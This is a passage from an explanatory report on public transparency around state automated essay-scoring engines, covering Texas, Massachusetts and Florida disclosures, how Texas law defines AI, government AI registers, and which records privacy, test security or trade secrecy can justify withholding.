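PowerSchool paid the thieves a ransom in return for a promise to delete the data. In May 2025 criminals were using the same records to demand money from individual school districts. A 19-year-old college student from Massachusetts pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that October.

PowerSchool does not score state essays, and a public report on how accurately an engine scores would not have helped the thief. The breach is better evidence against keeping identifying records longer than necessary. But auditors need old essays, so states have to balance that need against the risk of storing them.

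A state could keep the essays under random numbers, with each student's group (such as English learner) attached, and store the list of names separately. It could also keep fewer essays once appeals are over. Texas students wrote about 3.2 million essays in spring 2024. Keeping 20,000 at random for each of the eight questions would leave 160,000, or 5%. Any group that made up at least 4.5% of students would still supply the 900 essays an auditor would need for each question. But a student who later discovered a wrong score would find the evidence gone, so the state should give families a copy of each essay before deleting it.

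### What three states have published

Texas, Massachusetts and Florida have each published useful information about their engines. The table covers the documents mentioned so far, plus Massachusetts's public page on scoring and a Florida fact sheet.

| | Texas | Massachusetts | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of model in the engine | Not named | Not named | A language model and an older statistical model |
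| Agreement with human scorers | Figures for each question and student group | Trial results presented to the state board | Checks described, without results |
| Rules for unusual answers | Listed, with some exact limits | Unscorable essays go to a person | Listed, without exact limits |
| Student's own writing | Districts can download it | Schools see essays, but will not see the new shorter responses | Families and educators can see it |

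Texas has published the best evidence about accuracy, but Florida explains more clearly what is inside the engine. In its *2025–26 B.E.S.T. Writing Assessments Fact Sheet* (2025), the Florida Department of Education also promises districts the questions, source passages and annotated sample essays along with each student's work, so that staff can judge whether to query a score. Florida's writing test does not count towards graduation, which makes it easier to be open.

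People do not always find published information. The Eagle Eye, a Florida student newspaper, complained that the state had described its set of training essays only as "large". The slides for school leaders had said there were 5,000 essays for each trial question, each scored by at least two people.

Texas has also become more open. After the December 2023 tests, districts could view only answers that had scored zero, by appointment. In *Texas Assessment Program Updates for the 2025–2026 School Year* (2025), the Texas Education Agency told districts that from spring 2026 they could download written answers for a class, a school or the whole district as a PDF. A district can now look for odd scores across thousands of essays, as the assistant superintendent in Lowell did.

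Legislators and districts disagree with the agency about whether it gave them proper notice. State Representative Gina Hinojosa, who sat on the House Public Education Committee, wrote that she did not recall "ever receiving notice" of machine scoring, according to The Dallas Express. A spokesperson replied that the agency had informed the committee in August 2022. The Texas Tribune (2024) describes its testimony that month as the first mention of the agency's interest in automated scoring. Both sides could be right, because a legislator can easily forget an interest mentioned at a hearing sixteen months before it becomes policy.

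Districts had less time. The Texas Education Agency says it announced machine scoring in September 2023, three months before the first machine-scored test. Many people learned of it only in February 2024, after the engine had scored its first tests, when reports such as Texas Public Radio's *Most written responses on STAAR exams will be graded by a computer* (2024) followed up a Dallas Morning News story.

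Other states have given more notice. Florida briefed school leaders in May 2023, nearly a year before its new writing test first counted. Massachusetts's commissioner raised the idea with the state board in May 2018 and reported on a larger trial the following January, according to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education. The state was less open about the errors of 2025, which the public learned about from a television station.

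### Is a scoring engine "AI"?

Texas officials have resisted the term. Chris Rozunick, who directs development of the state's tests, told the San Antonio Report that the engine learns only from answers to one question and cannot apply what it learns to another. A local school trustee was unconvinced, and Walter Stroup, a former University of Texas education professor, told The Austin Chronicle that training a model on scored essays and having it rate new ones is still machine learning.

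The agency has also changed its wording. In December 2023 it wrote that it "trained" both the engine and its human scorers. In its technical report on the spring 2024 tests, it instead describes an engine that Cambium "programmed" and refers to "programmed human raters". Somebody appears to have replaced "trained" with "programmed" throughout, though the report gives no reason.

Officials are right that the engine is not generative AI, since it picks a score and doesn't generate text, but the claim that it is not AI at all is much harder to defend. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, the 2025 law on government AI, defines an AI system as one that "infers from provided information a method to generate outputs, such as predictions". An engine that learns from human scores how to predict more of them closely fits that definition.

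The label matters because disclosure duties depend on it. Under the 2025 law, state agencies must report their AI systems to the Department of Information Resources. The law sets stricter duties for systems that help decide who gets a government service, but it exempts software that performs "a narrow procedural task" or prepares for a later assessment. The education agency could argue that scoring one essay is a preparatory step, and a parent could answer that one essay can decide whether a student passes.

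Even if the parent won that argument, the public would learn little. The agency or its vendor would have to assess the system's risks and limitations, but the law makes that assessment confidential and lets the agency withhold it without asking the attorney general for a decision, the usual outside check when a Texas agency refuses a records request. The public would get a standard notice with general information about the system and its data.

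An earlier Texas law, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2060* of 2023, avoided much of the argument about the word by covering "automated decision systems". It separated software that makes final judgements "without human intervention" from software that informs a human's decision (Public.Law, *Tex. Gov't Code Section 2054.621*). The engine alone settled most written scores in spring 2024, so it appears to belong in the first group. Agencies had to list their systems by July 2024, and the education agency testified to the council overseeing the work, DeShong reported in *State Agencies Due to Submit AI Inventories*. It is unclear whether the agency listed the scoring engine.

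A law can also fail by leaving "artificial intelligence" undefined. *H.B. No. 167*, a bill by Texas legislator Garcia Hernandez, proposed banning artificial intelligence in scoring written answers but does not define the term. An agency that denies using AI could have read the ban as not applying to it. Rupp solves the problem for contracts by counting scoring engines as AI.

### Public registers

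Several governments now keep public registers of software that affects people's lives. Many people don't know these systems exist, and a register can tell them, but the early results are poor.

| Register | Basis | What is known of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | State law, due to expire in July 2028 | 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported 19 tools in the first round |
| US federal government | Executive order of 2020, then a 2022 law | 15 of 20 inventories had gaps or errors in a 2023 review; more than 1,700 uses reported in 2024 |
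| United Kingdom | Government policy, compulsory for central departments since February 2024 | 33 records by January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee |

New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) compared the state's list, published in December 2025, with what agencies had disclosed elsewhere. The Department of Motor Vehicles had reported two AI tools but not the facial recognition system it has used since 2010. Contract records showed that two agencies used Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service, but only one of them had reported it. The criminal justice agency was missing because the state's technology office had decided that none of the agency's products met the definition of AI. The office also warned that it had not independently validated the entries.

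The statute reproduced in New York State Senate's *Automated decision-making tool inventory* allows the office to leave out information that would endanger computer security or that the state's public records law protects, which can include trade secrets. New York Focus could not determine how many tools the state had withheld. The second list is due on December 30, 2026.

The federal inventory requires more of agencies, which must consider whether a use could harm people's rights or safety. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told New York Focus that the federal review process is also more detailed. But the Government Accountability Office's 2023 review found that most inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. The public list also largely excludes defence and intelligence uses.

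Britain's register is meant to give the most useful information about each tool, including its supplier, its data and how staff review its output. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. But a British essay-scoring engine would probably not have to be listed, because an exam board is not a government department. Texas's engine would not appear in the federal inventory either, because a state agency uses it.

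In each case an agency decides whether its own software counts, and an agency that forgets to list a tool faces no consequences unless somebody checks. New York Focus checked partly by using contract records, and a government could do so routinely by comparing its list with payments to software suppliers. This would miss free tools and features that suppliers add to products the agency already has, but it would catch large omissions with little effort. California reported no high-risk uses at all in 2025, and this comparison would be a good way to test that claim.

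### Which secrets are worth keeping

Privacy, the security of test questions and trade secrets are all legitimate grounds for withholding something. Each protects a fairly small set of records.

| Record | Ground for withholding it | Who could still see it |
|---|---|---|
| A student's essay and score | Privacy | The family, the school and an auditor |
| An essay question | Security, until the state retires it | Anyone, after that |
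| Agreement between engine and humans | Privacy, only for very small groups | Anyone |
| Rules for automatic zeros and human readings | A weak claim of trade secrecy | Anyone |
| Dates and versions of each model | None | Anyone |
| Training essays | Privacy, and sometimes security | An auditor |
| Code and trained models | Trade secrecy | An auditor, under a confidentiality agreement |

Privacy is a reason to keep a student's essay from strangers, but not from the student's parents or the school that taught the student, so it cannot justify Massachusetts's plan to withhold the new shorter responses from schools. Statistics can also reveal individual students' scores when a group is very small. If a school has three English learners and reports that all of them scored zero, everyone there knows each child's result. The usual remedy is to leave out very small groups, and a state's figures for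 hundreds of thousands of students do not raise the problem.

Question security has a stronger basis. Texas withheld answers from the December 2023 tests because it might use the questions again. But essay questions may be relatively cheap to replace. Scoring Florida's 5,000 trial answers to one question twice would cost about $100,000 at $10 a reading:

5,000 × 2 × $10 = $100,000

Writing the question, licensing a passage and collecting the trial answers would add to that cost. Texas has two high school English tests, so releasing both December essay questions every year might cost a few hundred thousand dollars. If the state would rather reuse the questions, it could let families read their child's essay at school under supervision, as it let districts do for essays that scored zero.

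Trade secrecy covers information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, which plainly includes a company's code and trained models. Rupp accepts that vendors will keep code and training data private, but expects them to tell the state what kinds of model they use and how the models perform. An engine's rate of agreement with human scorers is a fact about a public test, and the rules for automatic zeros are public policy.

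Cambium's experience suggests that disclosing these details does little harm to business. Florida described the two halves of its engine in 2023 and Texas published its thresholds for the 2024 tests, yet Cambium won New Jersey's contract and New Hampshire asked to extend its agreement. One contract win proves little in a market with so few bidders, but vendors would struggle to claim that such disclosures are ruinous. If a company insists on more secrecy than a fair appeal allows, the Houston ruling on teacher ratings suggests that the agency may have to stop using the secret scores.

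Publishing exact thresholds carries some risk of gaming. A student who knows that the software rejects an essay at 80% copied text could copy slightly less. Texas published the limit anyway, and human scorers would still catch some of these essays. A state worried about gaming could publish the rule and give the exact number only to its auditor.

New Jersey refused a June 2026 request for reliability data that nobody had yet calculated, and none of these grounds explains the refusal. Public records laws generally entitle people to documents that an agency already has, so a right to inspect would not have helped. The public would have needed a rule requiring the state to produce the figures before its board voted on the passing mark.
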